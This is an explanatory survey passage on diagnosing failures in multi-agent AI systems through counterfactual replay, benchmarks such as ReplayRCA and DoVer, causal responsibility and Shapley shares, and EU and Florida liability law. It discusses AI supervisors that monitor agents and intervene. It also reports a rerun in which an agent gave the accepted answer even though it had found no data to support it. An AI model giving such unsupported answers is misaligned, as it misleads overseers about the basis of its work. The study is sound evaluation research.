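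Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether the steps that language models blame for a failure actually lower the chance of success. Four models separately marked the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs by a software-repair agent. The researchers restarted the agent from many points in those runs and estimated its chance of success from each point. The chance didn't fall at all at 66% of the marked steps, and only 7 of the 188 answers named the step where it fell most. *VERSE* (2026) found that reading a failed run reveals the kind of failure far more reliably than the failing step.

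A step can matter even if the chance of success doesn't drop at that step. If V always misreads photo 17, restarting just before the misreading gives the same chance of success as restarting just after it, because V will misread the photo again. To find out whether the misreading matters, an engineer has to replace it with a correct reading and run the task again from there.

### Replace one action and keep a control

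Counterfactual replay does this in five steps:

1. Restore the run to its state just before the suspect action.
2. Replace that action with a corrected one.
3. Let the same agents continue on their own, and repeat this several times.
4. Restore the same state, keep the original action and continue equally often.
5. Subtract the success rate with the original action from the success rate with the correction.

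The runs with the original action are the control. They are needed because a language model's output can vary from run to run, so a failed job may succeed on the next attempt without any correction. A successful job can also fail when rerun. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 54 successful jobs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

The same agents that failed should continue the run after the step is changed, since a correction that is enough for a stronger model may not be enough for the one in the warehouse. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) studies how using a different agent for the replay weakens the test.

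Suppose the warehouse engineers run this test in a simulation for each of the three mistakes:

| Correction | Successes with it | Successes with the original action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| V reports "valve 8" | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60 points |
| P asks for a second reading | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60 points |
| C opens the photo and rejects the plan | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 100 points |

In the one run that failed after V's correction, R's gripper slipped on the handle. In the one run that succeeded with V's original answer, P happened to ask for a second reading.

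C's correction has the largest difference because it comes last. Once C approves the plan, no later check can correct it, so the original action always leads to failure. The difference measures how well a correction works at that point in the run, so having the largest one doesn't make C the most to blame. All three corrections seem to work.

### What five runs can show

Four successes against one is encouraging but weak evidence. If V's correction had no effect and the five successes fell randomly among the ten runs, at least four would be in the corrected group about 10% of the time. C's result is much stronger, since a five-to-none split would occur by chance one time in 252.

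Five runs also give only a very rough estimate of the size of an effect. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96% with V's correction, and from 4% to 62% without it.

In the earlier simulation, V misread the label in all 20 runs, and 12 of them (60%) still succeeded. If 60% is the true rate, five runs will produce at most one success about 9% of the time. The control's low success rate would then be partly bad luck, and correcting V's error would raise the success rate by much less than 60 points. To distinguish an 80% success rate from a 60% one fairly reliably, the engineers would need about 80 runs of each kind.

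Shen and colleagues ran 8 to 32 continuations from each point they tested, or about 331 for each failed run. That many is practical for short software tasks but not for most robot jobs. A team can reasonably start with five runs per suspected step and add more only where the result would change what it repairs.

### ReplayRCA

In October 2026, Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used this comparison to score language models on their diagnoses. A model reads the log of a failed run, picks a step t and proposes one replacement action a′. The score, called *causal repair*, is

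(1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

where aₜ is the original action, k is the number of continuations of each kind and Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails. Canale and Soulis used k = 5. By this formula, V's correction in the warehouse scores 4/5 − 1/5, or 60 points.

The failed runs come from a simulated online shop where a single agent handles jobs such as refunds and product recalls. A program, rather than a human or model, checks the final refunds, emails and stock. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three new attempts. They then replayed the agent's own action at the first irreversible step and dropped any failure where more than 20% of the continuations succeeded. This left 62 failures with an average of 66 steps. The diagnosing model can't send advice to the agent, so it can change the outcome only through its one action.

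Of the 13 models, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored highest on causal repair, with 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, with 32.3. The results don't establish a ranking, because none of the 78 pairwise differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models also used different levels of reasoning effort. The Claude models ran below their highest setting, and Haiku's score rose to 47.4 at that setting.

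Running a correction is a better test than judging how plausible it sounds, as one failure shows. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email at step 43 was incomplete. Seven models replaced the email with one that led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund at step 42, and all five continuations failed, although three in five succeeded with the original refund. This correction made the outcome worse, yet a benchmark based on labels might count step 42 as a near miss.

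The position of the chosen step also affected the score. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol always choose the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1, even though this shortcut does well on some label-based benchmarks.

A model can score high on ReplayRCA without finding where the problem began. If an agent doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, making it read the policy and correcting the amount may each work, and ReplayRCA accepts either fix.

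### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis also had models supervise the same agents during the run. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but it could intervene only once per run. It didn't know whether the run would fail, and the test included 25 runs that would succeed without help. Four models took part in both tests. These are their causal repair scores on the 62 failing runs:

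| Model | After the failure | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's gap was statistically significant. This model tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The agent could still make the same mistake after reading the document. The warehouse equivalent would be showing P the photo again instead of rejecting its plan.

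A team that needs a supervisor should therefore test candidates during runs rather than choose the one that writes the best diagnoses. It should also count false alarms. GPT-6 Luna intervened in 8 of the 25 runs that would have succeeded without help, while the other supervisors did so in one to three. These interventions did little harm in the simulated shop, but stopping a robot unnecessarily during a flood could do much more. The best choice may also be cheap, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, did about as well as the best supervisor.

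### From one agent to a team

Every ReplayRCA run has only one agent doing the work, so the scores may not hold for teams, although the procedure carries over. Restoring a team means restoring every agent's memory and any undelivered messages. Several models then continue at once, which adds randomness and makes the control more important. Another agent may also undo a good correction, as P would if it ignored V's corrected reading.

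Luan and colleagues tested replay on 536 failures by teams of agents doing web tasks. Their system records every answer from a model or tool. To restore a run, it restarts the team and feeds it the recorded answers up to a chosen step, then the agents continue live. The same failure recurred in 80.78% of replays, compared with 67.97% when the job restarted from scratch. The difference was about 10 percentage points when the replay reused two or three recorded steps and about 26 when it reused at least nine.

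They then compared ways of repairing the failures:

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start the whole job again | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step, with advice about the problem | 1 | 20.15% |

This is good evidence that a targeted change works better than trying again. The last method differs from the random one in both the step and the advice, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

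Some apparent repairs were luck. In one task, the system had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. On a rerun, it gave the accepted answer, 30%, but reported that it had relied on general weather patterns because it still had not found the data. Engineers should therefore check whether the original problem has gone, as well as whether the final answer is right.

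### DoVer

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes causes for a team's failure and tests them. A team often tries several plans in one run, and each may fail for a different reason, so DoVer splits the log wherever a new plan starts. For each part, a language model identifies a suspected mistake and edits either the orchestrator's plan or its instruction to another agent. DoVer then reruns the team three times from the edited step.

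DoVer sorts the results into four outcomes. The percentages are shares of the tested edits on two sets of hard tasks (AssistantBench and mixed GAIA tasks) and one easier set (GAIA level 1).

| Outcome | Condition | AssistantBench | GAIA, mixed | GAIA, level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated | At least two of three runs succeed | 15.3% | 16.2% | 34.9% |
| Partially validated | In at least two runs, the agents follow the edit and make clear progress | 4.2% | 5.1% | 12.7% |
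| Refuted | In at least two runs, the agents follow the edit without clear progress | 13.9% | 21.2% | 23.8% |
| Inconclusive | Anything else | 66.7% | 57.6% | 28.6% |

After the edits, 17.6% of runs succeeded on each of the two harder sets and 27.5% on the easier one. A different team, which worked on mathematics problems, succeeded in 49.0% of its runs after the edits.

Many tests were inconclusive because the agents couldn't carry out the edited instruction. In one case, the new instruction was to jump to the bottom of a page, but the web agent had no tool for this and scrolled down one screen instead. After the researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive. So a failed correction doesn't rule out the suspected step as the cause of the failure unless the agents carried out the correction.

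The main weakness is that Ma and colleagues describe no control runs that keep the original message. Suppose an edit is useless, but the team has a 30% chance of succeeding on each new attempt. At least two of three runs would then succeed 22% of the time, and DoVer would classify the cause as validated. Two other methods, which criticised the final answer and tried to improve it, repaired none of the 26 failures in the mixed GAIA set. This suggests that the failures were hard to fix at the end of a run, but it doesn't show how often the team would have recovered if rerun from an earlier point without an edit.

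### Failures made to order

Like *AgenTracer*, *Who&When Pro* (2026) creates failures with a known cause by inserting mistakes, but it replays the first part of a successful run exactly before adding the mistake. This produced 12,326 labelled failures from 26 benchmarks, compared with 184 in the original Who&When.

Repeating the run exactly up to the inserted mistake keeps the earlier steps the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that *AgenTracer* instead regenerates the whole run, so those steps may differ. Even with exact repetition, the steps after the mistake still vary. When Luan and colleagues reran successful jobs without inserting a mistake, more than half of the reruns failed. In a system that unreliable, some failures labeled as caused by the inserted mistake could have another cause. Continuing several times from the same point without the mistake would show how often the job fails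 anyway.

### Copies that agree and are still wrong

Replay depends on restoring the right state, which can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment where tools failed at random. They checked each restored copy with a hash, a short code that changes when the data changes. The five copies of each state had identical hashes and behaved identically when they continued, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

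The random numbers caused the differences. A program takes these from a long fixed sequence, and the saved state didn't include the program's position in that sequence. Each copy started at the same wrong position, so the copies agreed with one another but had different tool failures from the original. Saving the position removed every difference. A team should therefore compare restored copies with the original run, not just with each other.

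The final result never changed in this experiment, so checking only the result would have missed the problem. The result may have stayed the same because a fixed program did the work and retried failed tools. A language model might instead change its plan when a tool fails, but the experiment didn't test this.

Whether a restored state counts as the same also depends on what one compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in a simulated world of everyday apps. These are the numbers that matched the original in both of two attempts:

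| What had to match | Ordinary settings | Random numbers reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and test results | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 | 70 |

Most of the mismatches under ordinary settings were therefore only in the printed text, such as a login's expiry time. These are harmless when a program repeats recorded code, but a live agent reads the text and might act on it. Copies that match fully can also still differ. In one case, two copies passed every check in the first row, but the same next command then wrote different data because their random numbers differed.

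A replay can't restore some things outside the system. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run. Models on a provider's servers can also respond differently in a replay. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent such a model identical requests with the same seed, the answers differed in all four comparisons. Engineers who use these models can't expect to reproduce a single run exactly, but they can compare success rates over many runs.

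Replay results may also be biased towards failures that are easy to restore. Shen and colleagues could reconstruct only 70 of 94 selected runs and dropped the rest.

### Robots can't be rewound

After R closes valve 8, engineers can't return the water to where it was and rerun the step. They can instead repeat the situation, simulate it or replay only the parts that run in software.

*FactoryBench* (2026) repeats the situation with real machines. It records one normal run and several runs with a fault that starts at the same moment, keeping the starting conditions as similar as possible. It then pairs the normal run with the faulty run whose sensor readings before the fault are most similar. The differences between the two runs after that point show approximately what the fault changed. For the warehouse, this would mean building a practice wall with two valves.

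A simulation is cheaper if it resembles the real scene. *F4R* (2026) reconstructs the scene of a robot's failure from recorded images, trains the robot there and then returns it to the real task. *WhatIf* (2026) estimates the physical conditions of a failed attempt, such as friction, and simulates other actions under the same conditions. It calculates

regret = expected result of the best action − expected result of the action taken.

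A regret above zero means a different action would have been better, while zero means no available action would have helped. For example, if a valve has rusted solid, a different grip won't turn it, so the team needs another way to stop the water.

The simulator can be wrong, though. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) examines learned simulators that are insensitive to failure. If such a simulator shows R closing a rusty valve with any grip, the original action succeeds too, and comparing the two runs won't reveal the cause. Engineers should run the original action first. If it doesn't fail in the simulation as it did in reality, the simulator is missing something important.

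*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) notes that different faults can trigger the same test. For example, a dirty lens and a badly focused camera could both give D a blurred picture. The paper's method models each fault separately and compares the predicted test results with the real ones.

Rerunning the warehouse failure takes little physical simulation, because its causes are a misread label and two missed checks. Engineers can give V the real photo 17 again, let P and C continue, and stop when P sends R an order. The order shows which valve R would turn. Engineers need a physical simulation only to find out whether R could turn it.

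### Failures that need two repairs

In ReplayRCA, five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model's correction. Some failures combine several independent mistakes, and correcting one leaves the others. The 13 runs with at least three kinds of error averaged 13.4 points of causal repair, compared with 73.5 for the 12 runs where the only problems were a bad or missing email and a missing refund.

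Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, therefore look for *minimal repairs*. A set of corrections is a minimal repair if the run succeeds with all of them and fails if any are left out. A failure can have several minimal repairs.

Suppose D and S both wrongly report that the gas level is safe, and R drives into the gas. The minimal repairs depend on P's rule:

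| P sends R in if | Minimal repairs |
|---|---|
| Both readings are safe | Correct D, or correct S |
| At least one reading is safe | Correct D and S together |

Under the rule that requires only one safe reading, correcting only D or only S doesn't change the result. An engineer who tests one correction at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was at fault.

Testing every pair solves this but takes many replays. With n suspect messages, there are 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 tests, including one with no correction, so 14 suspects need 106. Li and colleagues reduce the number with a dependency graph:

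1. They drop every message that has no path to the failure.
2. They test each remaining message alone.
3. They test a pair only if neither message already works alone, the messages come from different agents, neither influences the other and both influence some later step.

They compared this search with others on 90 artificial failures. Of these, 30 had one cause, 30 could be repaired in more than one way, and 30 needed two corrections.

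| Search | Average replays | Found all minimal repairs | Same, for failures that need two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message at a time | 10.7 | 66.7% | 0% |
| Every message and pair | 56.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Messages and pairs selected by the graph | 25.3 | 100% | 100% |

The graph reduced the number of replays by 55% without missing a repair. On 24 arithmetic problems with a team of four language-model agents, it reduced the average number of model calls from 21 to 10, again without missing a repair. Running five continuations per test instead of one would increase the 25.3 replays to about 127.

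The tests were easier than real debugging in two ways. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so they had a correct version of every message to use as a replacement. The method also had the true graph. When the researchers hid 10% of the graph's connections at random, the share of failures for which the method found every repair fell from 100% to 55.2%.

The method also doesn't test repairs with more than two corrections, or pairs where one message influences the other. V, P and C form a chain of influence in the warehouse, but this does no harm because each correction works alone. If a failure needed corrections to both V and C, the method would miss that repair. When there are only a few suspects, it is safer to test every single correction and every pair. Five suspects have only 15 in total, and testing them all doesn't depend on a graph that may be incomplete.

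## Divide responsibility when several agents contributed

Correcting any one of V, P or C would have saved the warehouse run, so naming only one leaves out two others that contributed. A team may want to say how much each mattered, for example to decide which agent to improve first or how three suppliers should split a bill. Methods for working this out start from a definition of cause.

### What counts as a cause

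Courts widely use the *but-for test*, under which an act caused an injury if the injury wouldn't have happened without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes two cases where the test fails. In one, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had happened, so neither counts as a cause under the test. In the other, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw doesn't count as a cause even though her rock broke it.

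Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of *actual causation* handles both cases. It requires a model, which is a list of variables and equations that show how they affect one another. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some setting of the other variables under which the outcome depends on the event. The event must also be enough to bring about the outcome in that setting, even if the steps between them are held at what actually happened.
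3. The event includes nothing unnecessary. Dropping a match can be a cause of the fire, but dropping a match and sneezing can't.

The lightning is a cause because the fire would have depended on it if nobody had dropped a match. The same reasoning doesn't make Billy's throw a cause of the bottle breaking. The breaking would have depended on his throw if Suzy hadn't thrown, but his rock never hit the bottle, and with that fact held fixed, his throw isn't enough to break it.

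For the warehouse, let v be 1 if V misreads the label, p be 1 if P skips the second reading and c be 1 if C approves without checking. The run fails if f is 1. Either check would have caught the misreading, so

f = v × p × c.

V, P and C were all 1, and changing any one of them to 0 would have prevented the failure, so all three pass the but-for test.

Now suppose that the team stops a job only if both checks raise an objection, because single objections caused too many false alarms. One missing check is then enough to let the error through:

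f = v × max(p, c).

V still passes the but-for test, but P and C don't. If P had asked for the second reading, C would still have approved the plan and R would still have closed the wrong valve. P and C are both actual causes, though, because the outcome would have depended on P's omission if C had done its check, and on C's omission if P had asked for the reading.

### Degree of responsibility

In 2004, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this yes-or-no definition into a number. An actual cause has a *degree of responsibility* of

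1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on it. Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters has degree 1, because any of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change first, so each supporter has degree 1/6.

If either check alone would have been enough, V, P and C each have a degree of responsibility of 1. If the team needed both checks, V still has degree 1, but P and C each have degree 1/2 because the other would have to change first.

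The degree of responsibility also shows whether a component has a backup. Suppose V misreads the label, but both checks happen and either is enough to stop the job. Each check then has degree 1/2 for catching the error, because the other would have caught it alone. A component with degree 1 for a success has no backup, so Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree to measure fault tolerance. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

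### Blame depends on what the agent knew

The degree of responsibility assumes that all the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define *blame* as the expected degree of responsibility, given the information the agent had before it acted. It is the average degree of responsibility across all the situations that were possible given that information, weighted by the probability of each.

"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" gives the example of ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner and kill him. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

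In the original warehouse case, suppose P has data showing that V misreads 10% of labels and that C skips half of its checks. Skipping the second reading leads to failure with probability 0.1 × 0.5, so P's blame is 0.05. Suppose C has the same figure for V and can also see that P made no second reading. If C approves without checking, the run fails whenever V is wrong, so C's blame is 0.1. If V's information includes only the rule that two checks will follow, its blame is 0. All three have degree of responsibility 1, despite their different degrees of blame.

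These numbers are small because they measure the risk before the action, not how bad the result was. They also depend on whether one uses what an agent knew or what it should have known. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 given what the doctor knew, but high if the danger was well documented and a simple test would have revealed the patient's condition. For a software agent, a record of its inputs shows what information it had, but whether it should have been given more is a question about its developer.

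### Shapley shares

Degrees of responsibility don't add up to a fixed total, so they can't be used directly to split a bill. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, gives each agent a share of a fixed total. The calculation starts with every agent acting correctly, then switches them, one at a time, to what they actually did. The agent whose switch makes the run fail gets the whole share for that order. Each agent's Shapley value is its average share over all possible orders.

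| Order of switching | Either check is enough | Both checks are needed |
|---|---|---|
| V, P, C | C | P |
| V, C, P | P | C |
| P, V, C | C | V |
| P, C, V | V | V |
| C, V, P | P | V |
| C, P, V | V | V |

If either check is enough, the run fails only when all three agents have made their mistakes, so the last agent's mistake always triggers the failure. Each agent is last in two of the six possible orders. If both checks are needed, V's mistake triggers the failure in four orders, and P's and C's mistakes do so in one each.

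| | V | P | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either check is enough: degree | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Either check is enough: share | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Both checks are needed: degree | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Both checks are needed: share | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

V's degree stays the same while its share doubles. The degree measures how close an agent came to deciding the outcome regardless of what the others did. The share compares the agents with one another. In the second version, P's omission and C's omission can replace each other but nothing can replace V's misreading, so V's share grows and theirs shrink.

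Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, give a related example in which agents 1 and 3 are responsible as a pair, and so are agents 2 and 3. A degree of responsibility based on the smallest responsible group is 1/2 for all three agents, even though agent 3 belongs to both pairs. The Shapley value takes both pairs into account.

### Blame over many decisions

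Agents on a long job make many decisions, and each one changes the situation that the others face. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study the average result of such a team. The loss to be divided is the difference between the best possible result and the team's actual one. For each group of agents, they calculate how much of the loss the group could have recovered by acting as well as possible while everyone else carried on as before. They then compare five methods:

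- *Marginal contribution* blames an agent for what it could have recovered alone.
- The *Shapley value* averages what an agent adds over all orders.
- The *Banzhaf index* averages what an agent adds over all groups of the others, with equal weight for each group.
- *Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as it can without giving any group more than that group could have recovered.
- *Average participation*, their own method, splits what each group could have recovered equally among the members who can make a difference. It then averages over all groups.

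| Property | Marginal | Shapley | Banzhaf | Max-efficient | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total blame never exceeds the loss | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Total blame equals the loss | no | yes | no | no | weaker form |
| No group gets more than it could have recovered | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Equal contributions get equal blame | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Agents that make no difference get none | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
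| Blame depends only on what an agent adds, and rises with it | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Doing better never increases an agent's blame | yes | no | no | no | weaker form |

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method of dividing blame can simultaneously distribute the whole loss among the agents, treat equal agents equally, assign no blame to agents that make no difference, and guarantee that an agent's blame never increases when it does better.

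The Shapley value lacks the last property. Suppose a perfect warehouse job is worth 10 points, and C can check either every order, which takes time, or none.

| | C checks nothing | C checks everything |
|---|---|---|
| P as it is | 6 | 7 |
| P without mistakes | 10 | 8 |

With the actual P, checking improves the result from 6 to 7. But C's Shapley blame rises from 0.5 to 1, because it also depends on how C would do alongside a perfect P, where checking wastes 2 points. An operator who rewarded low blame would encourage C's developer to remove the checks.

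In a simulation, one agent steered a figure across a grid and a second agent could override it at a penalty. The researchers varied how accurate the second agent's model of the first was. The second agent performed best when its model was accurate, and marginal contribution and average participation assigned it the least blame in that case, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not.

In another simulation, all four agents chose the upper path through a graph, but the team scored points only if at least m of them took the lower one. Applying the formulas to this game gives the following totals, where 1 is the whole loss:

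| Agents needed (m) | Marginal | Shapley | Banzhaf | Max-efficient | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.07 |

Marginal contribution assigns no responsibility to either of two agents if both would have had to act differently to prevent the failure. In the warehouse example, it would assign none to P or C if both checks were needed, even though both agents broke their instructions. Replaying a run with one correction at a time has the same weakness.

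Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested what happens when the agents' behaviour is only partly known. Calculating the Shapley value from a best estimate usually gave an agent too much blame. Assigning each agent the lowest blame consistent with the data never did, but it left more of the loss unassigned as the uncertainty grew.

### Single runs and the cost of computing

An average over many runs doesn't explain one particular failure. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) apply actual causation to single runs and find that an unreliable agent can look less responsible than a reliable one. In their example, an assassin poisons a glass of water. If the assassin would have made no other attempt, the poisoning's degree of responsibility is 1. If the assassin would have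 tried again later, two actions have to change for the victim to survive, so the degree falls to 1/2. They correct this by not letting an agent's own further actions reduce its responsibility.

Even a short run can have many causes. The researchers used a card game for two teams of two. In one five-round game that ended in a 0–0 draw, they found 19 minimal sets of changes to one team's moves that would have made that team win. Their definition of cause also considers whether an agent would still have had the same information when it acted. Correcting two older definitions on this and a related point changed the players' total responsibility by as much as 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

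Finding all these causes takes a lot of computing. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, report that an exhaustive search of one game of Euchre with ten cards per player can take more than 10 billion steps. Their method, which concentrates on promising changes, found the exact degrees of responsibility in at most 420,000 steps. But that result assumed the random events in the game were known. When the method had to infer them from the players' moves, its largest error was at most 0.25 in more than three quarters of runs, and more computing couldn't always reduce the error.

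Shapley shares have a similar problem, because calculating them requires a value for every possible group of agents, and each value could take several replays. For a team of 20 agents, an investigator would have to estimate the shares from a random sample of the orders in which agents can join the group.

### When the best agent can still fail

Some failures might have happened even if everyone had done their best. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, leave that part of the risk unassigned. In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The chance of a crash depends on which cars brake:

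| Cars that don't brake | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| Only the first | 0.60 |
| Only the second | 0.20 |
| Both | 1 |

The Shapley shares are ½(0.60 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.20) = 0.64 for the first car and ½(0.20 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.60) = 0.24 for the second. They sum to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 was unavoidable.

The first car gets the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. If the second car had perfect brakes and still didn't use them, its share would rise from 0.24 to 0.60. This seems fair for a driver who could have prevented the crash and didn't try. It is less suitable for deciding which car to buy, since it makes the car with better brakes look worse. Mu and Najib show that the memory needed to calculate the shares grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though the calculation may still be slow.

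### What can change the shares

The shares also depend on which agents the model includes and how it groups them. R turned the valve, but the equations above leave it out because it followed its orders. Adding R's action as a fourth necessary condition gives all four agents degree 1 and reduces the Shapley shares from 1/3 to 1/4. If one company supplies both P and C, their combined share when counted separately is 2/3 if either check is enough and 1/3 if both are needed. Counted as one agent, they have a share of 1/2 in both cases. The company could therefore argue for whichever grouping gives it the smaller share.

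Halpern considers it an advantage that the result depends on the model, because people can then argue openly about which model is right. That is reasonable, but it means a share of responsibility should be reported with the equations used to calculate it.

The calculations so far use a perfect reader as the baseline for V, but a typical vision model might misread 10% of labels. If that model is the baseline, V's share in the original case falls from 33% to 30%, and the shares of P and C rise to 35% each. The change would be much larger if the photo were so blurred that most models misread it.

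**Omissions.** P and C contributed by not doing something, but so did everyone else who didn't look at the label, including D and the warehouse manager. The equations don't determine which omissions to include. It is most practical to count an omission only if the agent had an instruction to act, which is one reason to record delegated authority and rules before a run. This misses cases where somebody should have written a rule and didn't.

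An agent that does more tasks has more chances to contribute to a failure, so anyone comparing agents should use the rate of failures per task and allow for the difficulty of the tasks. If agent R contributes to 3 failures in 90 tasks and agent S to 1 in 10, R has the larger total, but S's rate is three times as high.

**Impossible tasks.** When P sent S to photograph the ceiling without a camera, S had no way to take the picture. A model that includes only actions S can perform gives it a responsibility degree of 0, but adding "takes the picture" as an option raises that to 1. The responsibility belongs with whoever left the camera in S's description and, if a check was possible, with whoever assigned the task without checking. If both mistakes were necessary for the failure, each party has a share of 1/2.

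### A causal share is not a legal share

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) point out that judgements of causal responsibility don't automatically become judgements of blame or legal responsibility. A court also asks who had a duty, what kind of damage the law covers and whether the claimant can prove the case. Software can't be sued or pay compensation, so the claim has to be against a person or an organisation.

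In the European Union, the main new rules are in Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products. Member states must apply them from 9 December 2026 to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier products.

The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a robot or in the cloud, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer, even if it builds it for its own use. Its liability doesn't depend on carelessness. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

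A single misreading wouldn't necessarily make V defective. If V's supplier stated that V misreads 10% of labels and needs a second check, the defect may instead be in a system that lets P skip that check.

If an integrator sold the whole warehouse system with a defective V built in, the integrator would be liable for the system. V's supplier would also be liable if V made the system defective, but would have a defence if the fault came from the integrator's design or instructions.

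If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Say the flood ruins €9,000 of furniture that a family had stored there, and the suppliers of V, P and C are all liable. The family can collect €9,000 from P's supplier alone, even if P's causal share is only 1/6. P's supplier can then try to recover part of it from the others under national law. Shapley shares might help in that dispute, but the directive doesn't require courts to use them. An integrator can agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from a very small software supplier.

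The directive makes complex cases easier to prove. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, for example with a full trace.

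But the directive wouldn't help the warehouse operator recover its own losses. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The operator would have to rely on its contracts or on other national law.

Under section 768.81 of Florida's statutes, each party generally pays only for its own percentage of fault, including in product liability cases. If three suppliers were each a third at fault and one was bankrupt, the family would lose a third of its compensation, whereas in the EU it could still collect everything from the other two. Whether software is a product is also less settled in Florida than in the EU. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot to proceed, but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas it expressed.

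### What contracts can do

Between companies, a contract often matters more than any causal calculation. Suppose the flood destroys €400,000 of the operator's stock and V's share is 1/3, or about €133,000. If V's supplier has limited its liability to €20,000, the operator might recover no more than that from the supplier. EU product rules don't allow such a limit to reduce what an injured person can claim, so it doesn't affect the family's €9,000.

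A useful contract would cover who keeps the traces, who can see them after a failure, which checks each party must perform and who has insurance. It could also include the equations and baseline for calculating shares, agreed before anyone knows which version would cost them less. This is harder when agents find each other over a network and start work within seconds, because their owners may have accepted only standard terms or may have no contract with each other.

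### Do chains of agents leave a gap?

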